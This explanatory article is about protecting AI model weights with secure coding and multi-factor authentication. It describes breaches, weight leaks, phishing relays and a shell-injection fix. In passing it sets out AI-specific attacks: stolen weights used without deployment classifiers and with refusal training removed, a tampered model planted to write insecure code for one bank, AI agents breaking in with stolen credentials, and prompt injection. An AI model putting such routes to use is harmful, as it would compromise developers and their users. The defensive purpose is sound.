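# Secure coding and multi-factor authentication for protecting AI models from theft and manipulation

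## What must be protected and how attackers reach it

Secure coding and multi-factor authentication (MFA) are two basic defences of computer systems. Secure coding covers the design, writing, review and testing practices that keep exploitable flaws out of software or find them early. MFA requires users to log in with at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone or hardware key; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Both defences matter to AI developers because a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who can run code on a machine with access to those files, or log in as a person with access, can copy or alter them.

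### The assets

The most valuable files hold the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Whoever has them can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government on how to protect weights from theft, and later graded protections into five security levels. It focused on weights because they embody everything that went into training. By the estimates it cites, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under $5 per million tokens (about 750,000 words), and knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

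Developers also guard the code that trains and serves their models, because it contains methods that competitors want. Code is harder to protect than weights because it is small, many engineers need to see it, and, as RAND points out, a person can memorize an architecture. There is also a market for it. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported that code on sale in September 2026 closely resembled material from a May leak at the French developer Mistral, which denied a new breach.

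Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it, but some belongs to customers who expect it to be kept secret. Anyone who can alter the data before training can influence what the model learns.

Secrets, in the technical sense of passwords, keys and tokens, also need protection. They are valuable only because they give access to everything else, and intruders often look for them first.

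### Misuse, theft and manipulation

A developer that offers its model over the internet keeps the weights and sends out only answers, so it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. People still abuse such services. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described a crime that Google's investigators call LLMJacking, in which intruders steal a company's access to a language model and resell it. Some victims ran up charges of $1 million before they cut the intruders off.

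Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in its account of the safeguards around Claude Opus 4 that compromised weights could let people use its models without deployment protections. Those protections include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. The classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so they do not screen a stolen copy. Training also puts a habit of refusing dangerous requests into the weights themselves, but whoever holds the weights can train it out. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and its holder can duplicate it at almost no cost.

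Theft here means a loss of secrecy. An intruder who copies a weights file to an outside server leaves the original in place and working. Manipulation is a loss of integrity, the property that code, weights or outputs have not been changed without authorization. For example, an intruder could replace the weights file with a version that writes insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain bank. Every customer would then be using a different model from the one the developer tested, even though nothing had left the company.

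A loss of secrecy at a supplier can lead to altered software at its customer. In October 2026 intruders got into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the code-editor company Cursor traced an incident of its own to a key it had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to a store of records from coding agents. The records contained credentials, which led to a tampered extension in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace.

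### An attack in four stages

Take an invented developer, Tarn Labs, which sells access to its model and keeps two terabytes of weights on an internal storage system. (RAND describes the weights of frontier models, those at or near the best capability of the day, as terabytes in size.)

One way an outside attacker can get in is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration. Tarn's help-desk site accepts uploads, and the program that opens them mishandles certain malformed files in a way that lets the sender run programs on the server. This is called remote code execution. If the program's maker has issued a patch, a corrected version, Tarn is safe from the flaw once it installs the patch. If the maker does not yet know of the flaw or has not yet fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day, and Tarn has no patch to install. Secure coding helps prevent these attacks by keeping such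 flaws out of the program or finding them before an attacker does.

The other way in is through a stolen credential, the password, key or token that a person or program presents to prove identity. For example, an employee might type a password into a fake login page, and the attacker then enters it on the real one. MFA helps because the password alone no longer opens the account, but how well it protects against a fake page depends on the kind of second proof.

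An insider misuses legitimate access, sometimes under pressure from someone else. For example, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accuse a former engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room to capture talk about OpenAI's technology. A supply chain attack reaches its target through software, equipment or suppliers that the target trusts. Greig reported that Fireworks suffered such an attack in late October 2026, when intruders first attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines and then moved from there to the machines themselves.

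At Tarn, the help-desk server holds nothing worth stealing, so the attacker's second stage is to gain wider access. The attacker searches the server for a route to other machines and finds a credential that a programmer once left in a settings file. The next machine checks the credential in two steps. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization establishes what that person or program may do. A stolen credential passes authentication, so the damage depends on authorization. The rule of least privilege gives each person and program only the access its task needs. Under that rule, the help-desk program could have read only help-desk tickets, but somebody at Tarn had given it access to the whole engineering network to save time.

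Secure coding helps at this stage too, by keeping credentials out of files like that one and making programs check permissions on every request. MFA helps if Tarn requires it again for internal systems, not only at the initial login. It does little to protect credentials that programs use with each other, because no person is there to touch a security key or read a code from a phone.

In the third stage, the attacker reaches the weights. Tarn cannot disconnect them because customers expect answers at any hour, and RAND lists this need for constant availability among the limits on how far a developer can isolate a model. However, most uses do not require anyone to read the files, so Tarn can put the weights behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. A coding error in that interface could still expose the files. The few employees who need the files log in with MFA, and Anthropic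 also requires a second person to authorize access to the weights.

The attacker's last step is to copy or change the model. The model's size slows theft. Copying two terabytes out of Tarn takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If Tarn caps outgoing traffic from the storage system at ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, during which someone may notice. Anthropic has put preliminary limits of this kind in place and hopes eventually to make them so tight that even an intruder deep in its systems would struggle to finish before being detected. A cap does little against manipulation, because an attacker can change the model without sending the weights anywhere. To prevent manipulation, Tarn depends on code that checks a file before loading it and on strong logins for the accounts that can publish a new version.

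Because each defence covers a different route, the failure of one can undo the other. Three researchers at the security startup Hacktron, working with the help of Claude, showed this to OpenAI in June 2026, as Deutscher (2026) describes in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. OpenAI's user forum ran on the discussion software Discourse, which relied on an open-source tool to process images. The tool's developers had fixed a memory flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the patch. Control of the forum was serious mainly because OpenAI's single sign-on system, through which employees log in to many services at once, contained a configuration mistake. The same system governed staff accounts on the forum and access to sensitive internal systems. The researchers took over an employee's account and reached OpenAI's internal code.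 OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of their report.

In the first Fireworks breach, the intruders used the company's own internal credentials to get into customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Uber, another customer, has said that an attacker used valid credentials to read driver's license data and that its alerts never fired, as David recounts. Better code at the point of entry does not help much when an attacker has valid credentials. Attackers also combine the methods, as in the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where AI agents used both stolen credentials and zero-days, according to OpenAI.

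### The public record of stolen weights

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta had granted researchers access on request, and within about a week copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. The second was a Mistral model in early 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of an early-access customer. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. Secure code and strict logins can't stop people with legitimate copies from passing them on, which is one reason developers now restrict who can hold the files.

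The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count if "theft" means taking weights without authorized access and the two earlier cases were leaks by people who had that access.

The Fireworks breach is the closest to a confirmed case since. In its November notice, Fireworks said that for a limited set of accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese press summary, lists unfinished model weights among the data that the intruders accessed. The models belonged to customers. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and access to part of a model does not prove that anyone stole a working one. No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's finished weights appears to have become public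 by early December 2026.

Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that US law enforcement and intelligence officials had accused Chinese AI companies of a different kind of copying. It is called distillation, and it means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without taking its weights.

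The short list of known cases should give developers little comfort. Copying leaves the originals in place, so an owner learns of it only from traces in its logs or because the copy turns up. LLaMA and the Mistral model turned up because the leakers published them. An intelligence service that wanted to study or use a model quietly would have good reason not to publish it. RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes a few advanced ones, used by some states, that several experts vouched for although no public evidence existed.

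Owners who notice an intrusion may underestimate it at first. On 9 October Fireworks reported that internal secrets had been accessed but that it had seen no sign of account or model data leaking. A month later, after a second intrusion and further investigation, it included the unfinished weights in its list of what had been accessed. The public can also learn of a problem late, even when the owner finds it promptly. The route into OpenAI's code became news on 18 September, almost three months after OpenAI had closed it.

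Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 20 per cent chance that some frontier developer loses its weights in a given year, and expects 30 per cent of such thefts to become public within that year. After a year with no public report of a theft, the estimate should fall to 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15 per cent. If 95 per cent of thefts became public, it should fall to about 1 per cent. The result depends heavily on the disclosure rate, which nobody knows. The rate is probably higher for thefts by criminals, who have to advertise what they want to sell, than for thefts by states. The absence of frontier weights from criminal markets is therefore some evidence that criminals have not obtained them, but much weaker evidence that intelligence services have not.

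## How multi-factor authentication came to resist phishing

### Why passwords failed

A user proves they know a password by revealing it, so whoever runs the page where they type it can then use it elsewhere. Many of the problems with passwords come from this, and the rest come from the limits of human memory.

People can remember only a few passwords, so they reuse them. When one site's passwords leak, criminals try the same names and passwords on other sites. People also pick predictable words, and an attacker who tries one common password against thousands of accounts will open some of them without making enough wrong guesses on any one account to lock it. Well-run sites store hashes instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is a scrambled value that a computer can calculate from a password but cannot easily reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can still test guesses against them without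 contacting the site. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, and a machine that tests ten billion a second can try them all in 21 seconds.

Longer passwords and slower hash functions can defeat that kind of guessing. They don't help against phishing, which uses fake messages and pages to get people's credentials, because a victim will type a strong password into a fake page as readily as a weak one. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study of Google logins, sampled 400,000 accounts whose valid passwords thieves had stolen over about three months in 2018. AI accounts have since become targets as well. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions a collection of allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts, and hackers who used a compromised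 account at an outside AI service to get into internal systems at the web-hosting company Vercel.

### Codes and approvals

Most people first used multi-factor authentication through text-message codes, because these needed no new equipment. The site texts a random code to the phone number on file, and the user must enter it before it expires to log in. Someone who bought the password from a leaked list does not have the phone, so they can't receive the code. However, the site only checks who controls the phone number, and phone companies can reassign numbers. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or bribes a phone company's staff to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, and then receives the codes.

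Authenticator apps removed the phone company from the process. When the user sets up the app, the site and the app agree on a secret key K, usually by means of a square barcode that the user scans. From then on, each can calculate the same code without contacting the other. Both count the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970, run K and the count through a keyed hash function called HMAC, and keep six digits of the result:

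code = truncate(HMAC(K, ⌊t/30⌋)) mod 1,000,000

where t is the time in seconds. A SIM swap gains the criminal nothing here. But the site has to store K, so a thief who copies the site's list of keys can calculate everyone's codes.

Like passwords, both kinds of code are also vulnerable because the user types them into a page. A phishing page can exploit this by relaying what the victim types to the real site. When the victim enters a name and password, the attacker's software immediately enters them on the real site. When the real site prompts for a code, the fake page does too, and the software passes on the victim's code before it expires. The real site then opens a session for the attacker. Doerfler and colleagues point out that an app that generates codes cannot detect which site the victim is visiting.

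Criminals no longer need to build such a relay themselves. In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects web traffic, reported that it and Microsoft had disrupted RaccoonO365, which rented out phishing kits aimed at Microsoft 365 logins. The service could get past MFA, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Participates in Global Operation to Disrupt RaccoonO365*.

Push approvals replaced the code with a tap. The site sends a notification to an app on the user's registered phone, and the user approves or refuses. The notification can show the device and location of the login attempt, so an alert user may notice that it comes from the wrong country. But approving is very easy, and an attacker who has the password can keep triggering requests until the user gives in.

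This happened at Uber in September 2022. By Uber's account, the attacker probably bought a contractor's password after malware stole it from the contractor's own device. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools.

Many companies have since adopted number matching, in which the login page displays a number that the user must enter in the app. A user who is not logging in sees no number, so they can no longer approve an attacker's login by tapping a prompt out of fatigue. A relay page can still defeat this check by copying the number from the real site and showing it to the victim.

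### Security keys and passkeys

Security keys provided a lasting fix for phishing because they don't rely on people to judge whether a page is genuine. A security key is a small device that signs login messages, and the browser includes the page's address in each message. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, published the first standard for these keys in 2014. That standard's successor, FIDO2, has two parts. WebAuthn, a web standard since 2019, covers the exchange between the site and the browser, and a second protocol covers the exchange between the browser and the device.

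Suppose a developer called Tarn Labs runs its staff login at login.tarn.example. An employee first registers a device there. The device creates a pair of numbers: a private key, which stays on the device, and a public key, which it sends to Tarn. The private key can produce signatures that anyone with the public key can check, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The device ties the pair to Tarn's domain.

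Each later login goes as follows:

1. Tarn's site sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser makes a record of the challenge and the address of the page that requested the login. It takes the address from its own connection, so neither the page nor the user can supply a false one.
3. The device finds the key pair for that domain, waits for the employee's touch and signs.
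4. The site uses the stored public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

The device returns Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C)), where SHA-256 is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. A is the device's own data, which includes a hash of the domain and records whether the user touched the device. C is the browser's record.

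Suppose the employee follows a link to tarn-login.example, a perfect copy of Tarn's page. The attacker's software opens the real login page, receives a genuine challenge and forwards it to the copy. If the copy requests a signature under Tarn's domain, the browser rejects the request because the page does not belong to that domain. If the copy requests a signature under its own domain, the device has no key pair to use. Even if the attacker had tricked the employee into registering the device on the fake site, the device would have created a different key pair, and its signature would fail Tarn's check. The attacker therefore has no valid signature to relay, even if the employee is completely fooled. An old signature does not work either, because each login has a new challenge. A thief who breaks into Tarn's login database finds only public keys.

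The protection depends on correct software at both ends. WebAuthn lets a site register a key for a whole domain, such as tarn.example, so that several services can share it. A page on Tarn's help-desk site, help.tarn.example, could then request a signature. The browser's record would contain the help-desk address, and a correctly written login server would reject it. If the programmers left out the check for an exact address match, the server might accept it, and an attacker who had taken over the help-desk site could log in as staff.

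Passkeys brought the same mechanism to people who don't own a separate device. A passkey is a FIDO key pair that replaces a password and can be stored on a phone or laptop. The user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, which the device checks locally, so one action shows both possession of the device and a second factor. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports three billion passkeys in use. Many of these are synced among the user's devices by a service such as Apple's or Google's. Syncing lets a user who loses a phone keep the passkey, but it also makes the passkey depend on the security of the cloud account. A passkey on a hardware key stays on that device, where an attacker cannot copy it remotely.

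The US standards institute NIST built these distinctions into SP 800-63B-4, the edition of its authentication guidelines completed in summer 2025. Federal agencies must follow them, and many companies choose to. The guidelines define three levels of assurance. The lowest allows a single factor. The middle level requires two, and the site must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. The highest requires phishing resistance and a private key that cannot leave its device, which excludes synced passkeys. No method in which the user types in a code counts as phishing-resistant. NIST also restricts codes sent over the telephone network. An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative and warn users of the risk. Where a password is the only factor, NIST asks for at least 15 characters. It also tells sites to stop demanding special characters and routine password changes.

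### What the measurements show

Doerfler and colleagues had unusual access to data on real attacks because most of them worked at Google. They matched records of stolen credentials with Google logins between February and May 2018. When a login looked suspicious, Google demanded extra proof, called a challenge, and the researchers counted how often the attacker passed. Their data covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular people, the last group involving only 214 accounts.

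| Challenge | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | too few cases |
| Text-message code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| App-generated code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | too few cases |
| Approval on the phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | 2 of 2 attacks |

*Share of challenges that attackers did not pass, with margins of error in percentage points. Source: Doerfler and colleagues.*

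Every challenge that depended on a phone stopped the bots, but phishers passed 4 per cent of text-message challenges and 1 per cent of approval requests. The researchers attributed this difference mainly to the device and location details that an approval request displays. Questions about facts did badly because a phishing page can ask for the same facts. App codes did not clearly beat text messages, which makes sense if most of the successful phishers were relaying codes, since a relay works equally well on both.

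The perfect score for security keys rests on very little data. Its 28-point margin of error suggests a sample of only about a dozen challenges. The way keys work is a better reason to expect them to stop phishing, and these few cases are consistent with it.

The design also slightly overstates how well the other methods work, because it counts an attacker who skipped a challenge as stopped. Phishers skipped 45 per cent of the approvals and 38 per cent of the text-message codes, and some of them may have tried another way in. In the phishing sample, Google's system issued its challenges because the login came from a country new to the account, so an attacker who can imitate the victim's usual location may never face one. Milka, a Google engineer who works against account takeovers, has presented evidence that attackers collect this sort of risk data along with the answers to challenges.

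The other large measurement comes from Microsoft. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts that organisations provide to their staff and customers through Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service. Victims often fail to report break-ins, and Microsoft could not review every suspicious account by hand, so the researchers used a method that epidemiologists use to count drug users. Specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of all compromised accounts these cases made up. For accounts with MFA, the share was about 2.6 per cent, which implies roughly 59,000 compromised accounts (1,525 divided by 0.026). For accounts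 without MFA, the estimate was about 7.1 million.

Over those five months, attackers compromised 0.0079 per cent of accounts with MFA and 1.0071 per cent of accounts without it. The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 per cent. The paper also reports that more than 99.99 per cent of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but this figure is less informative because about 99 per cent of accounts without MFA stayed secure too. The 99.22 per cent figure compares organisations that chose MFA with organisations that did not, and the first group may well have been more careful in other ways.

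A second test in the same paper is more relevant to defenders. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had demonstrably tried to enter with the password. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. It failed in 1.66 per cent of cases with text-message codes, 0.99 per cent with app codes and 0.97 per cent with approvals in Microsoft's app. The researchers did not report results for security keys.

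These numbers are enough to show that, for most organisations, any second factor is far better than none. They are much less useful for judging the risk from an attacker who wants one particular company's model, because that attacker can try many employees and needs only one success. If the attacker has the passwords of 100 employees and tries each account once, with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past MFA each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Repeated attempts on a single victim have a similar effect. If text-message codes stop 76 per cent of targeted attempts, as in the Google data, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 56 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a victim may become suspicious or an attacker may learn from failure, but an average over millions of mostly random attacks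 does not show how the risk builds up over repeated attempts. Both studies also predate the 2025 phishing business described above, and no public study since appears to have measured how security keys perform against a large number of targeted attacks.

### One campaign, two companies

The best evidence of how logins hold up against a determined attacker comes from the summer of 2022, when the same phishing campaign reached two companies with different login methods. One was Twilio, which sends text messages, including login codes, for other businesses. Its employees received texts that led to a fake login page, and some entered their credentials. The intruders got into Twilio's internal systems and reached the data of 209 customers, including the messaging service Signal. The attack thus also undermined the second factor at Signal, which warned that the phone numbers or text-message codes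 of about 1,900 users might have been exposed.

Cloudflare (2022) described a phishing attack on its own employees. On 20 July, at least 76 of them received similar text messages within a minute. The texts linked to a copy of the company's login page, on a domain that the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. Three employees entered their passwords, which the page immediately forwarded to the attackers through the messaging app Telegram. The page was also set up to forward a one-time code.

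Cloudflare had given every employee a security key and required it, rather than a code, for every application. Its logs recorded attempts to log in with the correct passwords, but all of them failed because the attackers did not have the keys. The attackers' server also held evidence that they were targeting Twilio.

The failed logins at Cloudflare are direct evidence that its security keys worked, because the attackers had already stolen three employees' passwords and still could not get in. The comparison with Twilio is weaker evidence, because Cloudflare had other strengths. Its staff began to report the texts within minutes, and its security team blocked the domain and reset the three passwords. Cloudflare also sells some of the products that it credits. After its own breach, Twilio decided to issue security keys to all its staff.

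### Ways around a strong login

After login, a site issues a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request so that the user doesn't have to present the key again. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session without logging in. In October 2023, intruders broke into the customer-support system of Okta, which runs Cloudflare's login service, and found a session token in files that a Cloudflare employee had uploaded with a support request. Cloudflare's keys did not stop them from using the token to enter its systems. The following month they returned using service credentials (which programs use to log in) that Cloudflare had failed to replace.

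Short sessions limit how long a stolen token is useful. NIST's guidelines recommend a new login at least every 24 hours at the middle level of assurance and require one every 12 hours at the highest. Users can also end sessions they don't recognise. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* that ChatGPT users gained an Active Sessions control in June.

Device-bound sessions extend the idea of the security key to the period after login. Google announced a version for its Chrome browser in 2024. The browser creates a key pair for the session and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, if it has one. The site issues tokens that last only minutes, and the browser must sign a new challenge with the private key to renew them. A thief who copies a token to another machine can use it only until it expires, because the thief does not have the key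 needed to renew it.

Malware on the user's own computer is a harder problem, because it can act through the genuine browser while the user is logged in. The phishing page that targeted Cloudflare's staff was designed to download remote-control software after they entered their login code, although no employee got that far. Companies usually counter this threat by checking the device as well as the person. The login system admits only computers that the company manages, and it checks whether they have current updates and working security software. It can also require the user to touch the security key again before a sensitive action, such as adding a new key. Otherwise, an intruder in a live session could register a key and keep access after the company ends the session. These measures give malware fewer opportunities, but they do not make an infected computer safe.

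Attackers may also avoid the login and claim to have lost the key. If a site resets accounts by email, each account is only as safe as the email account behind it. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) describes a way to draw these dependencies as a graph and score them, and applies it to real users' accounts. Doerfler and colleagues found signs of the problem at Google, where phishers passed 8 per cent of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, probably in part because they already controlled that address. The remedy is to make recovery as strong as login, for example by registering two keys at the start and locking one away.

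Companies often leave account recovery to a help desk, whose staff are inclined to help callers. In a 2025 lawsuit, Clorox claims that an intruder got into its network in 2023 by phoning the help desk that the contractor Cognizant ran for it. According to Clorox, the agents reset the caller's password and MFA without checking who was calling. Cognizant disputes that it was to blame. It is safer for the agent to call back on a number already on file or have the employee's manager confirm the request over video, and to delay the reset for accounts with valuable access.

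Attackers can bypass a strong login method if older, weaker ones remain switched on. In late 2023, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no MFA, then used the account to reach senior executives' email. Administrators have to find and close such accounts and disable old email protocols that accept only a password. They also have to stop users from choosing a weaker method when the strong one fails. Google's system in the 2018 data already did this by not letting users who failed a challenge switch to an easier class of challenge.

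This strictness makes logins harder to complete, which helps to explain why weak methods remain in use. Among Google users with two-factor login, 67 per cent of security-key challenges ended in success, against 82 per cent for text-message codes. Nearly everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so the difficulty was mostly having it to hand.

### Protecting a customer's account and protecting the weights

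OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) describes an optional setting for customers that combines many of these countermeasures. It disables password login and requires passkeys or security keys, shortens sessions, and alerts users to new logins. It also disables recovery by email and text message, leaving only backup passkeys, security keys and recovery keys. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access to an enrolled account, so an impostor gains nothing by deceiving them, but they also cannot help a user who loses every key. The alerts are useful only if users can interpret them. In *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues examined the login notices and activity logs of 100 popular services and found the three faults named in the title.

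OpenAI made the setting compulsory for some members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. From 1 June, individual members who used the most permissive of these models had to switch the setting on. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant. In July OpenAI tightened the rule, as Chong (2026) announced for the key maker Yubico in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Since 1 September individual members have needed a passkey on a physical device, so a synced passkey is no longer enough. Those who do not comply keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

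The login rule makes sense only with an identity check, in which applicants show a government ID and OpenAI considers other signals, such as the health of their device. The check links a real person to the account, and the key then shows at each login that the same device is present. A member could still lend the key to someone else, so OpenAI also monitors for misuse.

A stolen programme account would be valuable to an attacker. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the default model declines to write a working attack on a published vulnerability, while the same model with trusted access writes one for a test system. The trade outlet it-daily reports in *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* that, in a test with requests about subjects such as bypassing logins, the later GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards answered 1.5 per cent, compared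 with 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Even so, someone who stole such an account would gain only the use of a model, which OpenAI could cut off. The weights are protected by the logins of the company's own staff. OpenAI also relies on hardware for these, using Yubico's keys to protect its employees and infrastructure, according to the FIDO Alliance article. An employee's account can give access to far more than a customer's, so some developers add two-party control, which prevents anyone from reaching the weights with just one person's login. However strong the staff logins are, attackers could still reach the weights through service credentials or software flaws.

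## Secure coding: from fixing bugs to a development standard

An attacker who finds the right flaw in a program does not need a login, because they can take over the program's own access. Most such flaws are ordinary mistakes that programmers have often made before. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a public catalogue of these mistakes that dates from 2006. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a specific problem in a specific product, from a weakness, which is the kind of mistake that allowed it. A patch removes one vulnerability, while secure coding aims to keep the same kind of mistake out of future programs.

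### Three classes of flaw

Memory errors occur mainly in programs written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory. Suppose a programmer at Tarn Labs, the invented developer, reserves 256 bytes for the title of an uploaded image and copies in whatever title the file contains. A longer title overwrites the memory next to it. If that memory determines which instruction the program runs next, a carefully built file can make the program run the attacker's instructions. Reading past the end of a reserved area leaks data instead. The Heartbleed flaw, made public in 2014, let outsiders read passwords and private keys from web servers' memory this way. Programs also sometimes keep using memory after releasing it, when it may hold data that an attacker supplied. The flaw that gave researchers a route to OpenAI's internal code in June 2026 was a memory error in an image-processing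 tool.

Injection happens when a program mixes data with commands and passes the mixture to other software, which then treats some of the data as commands.

An attacker can exploit a missing permission check without malformed input. Suppose Tarn's researchers download training results from a web address that contains the job's number. The site checks that the user has logged in, but not that the job belongs to the user's team, so anyone on the staff who enters a different number gets another team's model. Strong MFA doesn't prevent this, because the user is who they claim to be.

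### An injection flaw and its repair

Tarn has an internal web page for launching training jobs. A researcher types a name for the job and presses a button, and the server runs these two lines of Python:

```python
command = "train --name " + job_name
subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The first line appends the researcher's text to a partial command. The second passes the result to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on a server. With a name like "june-test", this works as intended. But the shell treats some punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of another, and it cannot distinguish the characters Tarn's programmer wrote from those the user entered. Someone could put a second command in the name field, and the server would run it with the launcher's access, which is broad because the launcher has to read training data and write weights.

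Tarn could try to filter out the dangerous punctuation. However, shells give special meaning to many characters, the rules differ from one shell to another, and a single omission leaves the flaw open. The better repair is to stop using the shell:

```python
subprocess.run(["train", "--name", job_name])
```

Now the program gives the operating system a list of three separate items. The operating system starts `train` and passes it the other two. Nothing searches the text for commands, so whatever the user types is treated only as a name. This removes the whole class of flaw from the launcher because the programmer no longer has to predict what an attacker might type. Tarn can also have its build system reject any code that passes text to a shell, which keeps the mistake out of its other programs. Database software offers a similar separation through queries with marked gaps for the user's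 values.

The launcher still needs other checks. The `train` program might use the name as part of a file path, so it would be sensible to accept only letters, digits and hyphens. The launcher also has to check whether this user is allowed to start a job.

Language models have no equivalent of the list for separating instructions from data. A developer's instructions and a stranger's document reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model may follow instructions in the document. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes this blurring of code and data as a challenge particular to AI. Programmers can still enforce the separation outside the model. For example, if a model chooses the job name, the launcher should handle that name exactly as it would one typed by a stranger.

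### From patching to prevention

Software makers used to deal with flaws mostly by issuing patches after release. Customers remained exposed until they installed the patch, and attackers could study it to find the flaw. In 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected several hundred thousand servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, and thousands of Windows engineers stopped other work to look for flaws in existing code.

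Microsoft turned that effort into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Engineers had to take security training, analyse likely attacks during design, avoid a list of dangerous functions, run checking tools and pass a final security review before release. Microsoft later reported that Windows Server 2003 had fewer than half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over a comparable period after release. This is encouraging, but the count is Microsoft's own, and Windows Server 2003 also came with more features switched off, which alone would have reduced the number.

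Other companies and industry groups wrote their own versions. NIST drew on these for its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), first published in 2020 and revised after a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) describes existing practices in a common vocabulary, without adding new ones, so that a buyer can ask a supplier precise questions. It recommends dealing with security as early as possible because late repairs generally cost more. The framework has 19 practices in four groups.

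**Prepare the Organization** covers the people, rules and tools needed before anyone writes code. Tarn would decide which kinds of flaw block a release, name a team responsible for the launcher, and train its researchers as well as its engineers. This group also covers programmers' computers. Souppaya and colleagues suggest using MFA for all access to them and separating development systems from those that serve customers.

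**Protect the Software** is about theft and tampering. Tarn would let only a few people change the launcher's code, have the responsible team approve every change, and keep a record of the components in each release. It also includes signed changes and build records, which let others verify where the code came from.

**Produce Well-Secured Software** is the largest group, with eight practices that range from design to testing and default settings. For the launcher, Tarn would use its existing, well-tested login and permission software instead of writing a new version. It would also keep each new job's results private unless the researcher chooses to share them.

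**Respond to Vulnerabilities** begins when someone finds a flaw in released software. If a researcher reports the injection flaw, Tarn repairs the launcher, finds out why the mistake happened, and searches its other programs for the same pattern. Souppaya and colleagues want producers to eliminate the whole class of flaw without waiting for outsiders to report each instance.

### What each check catches and misses

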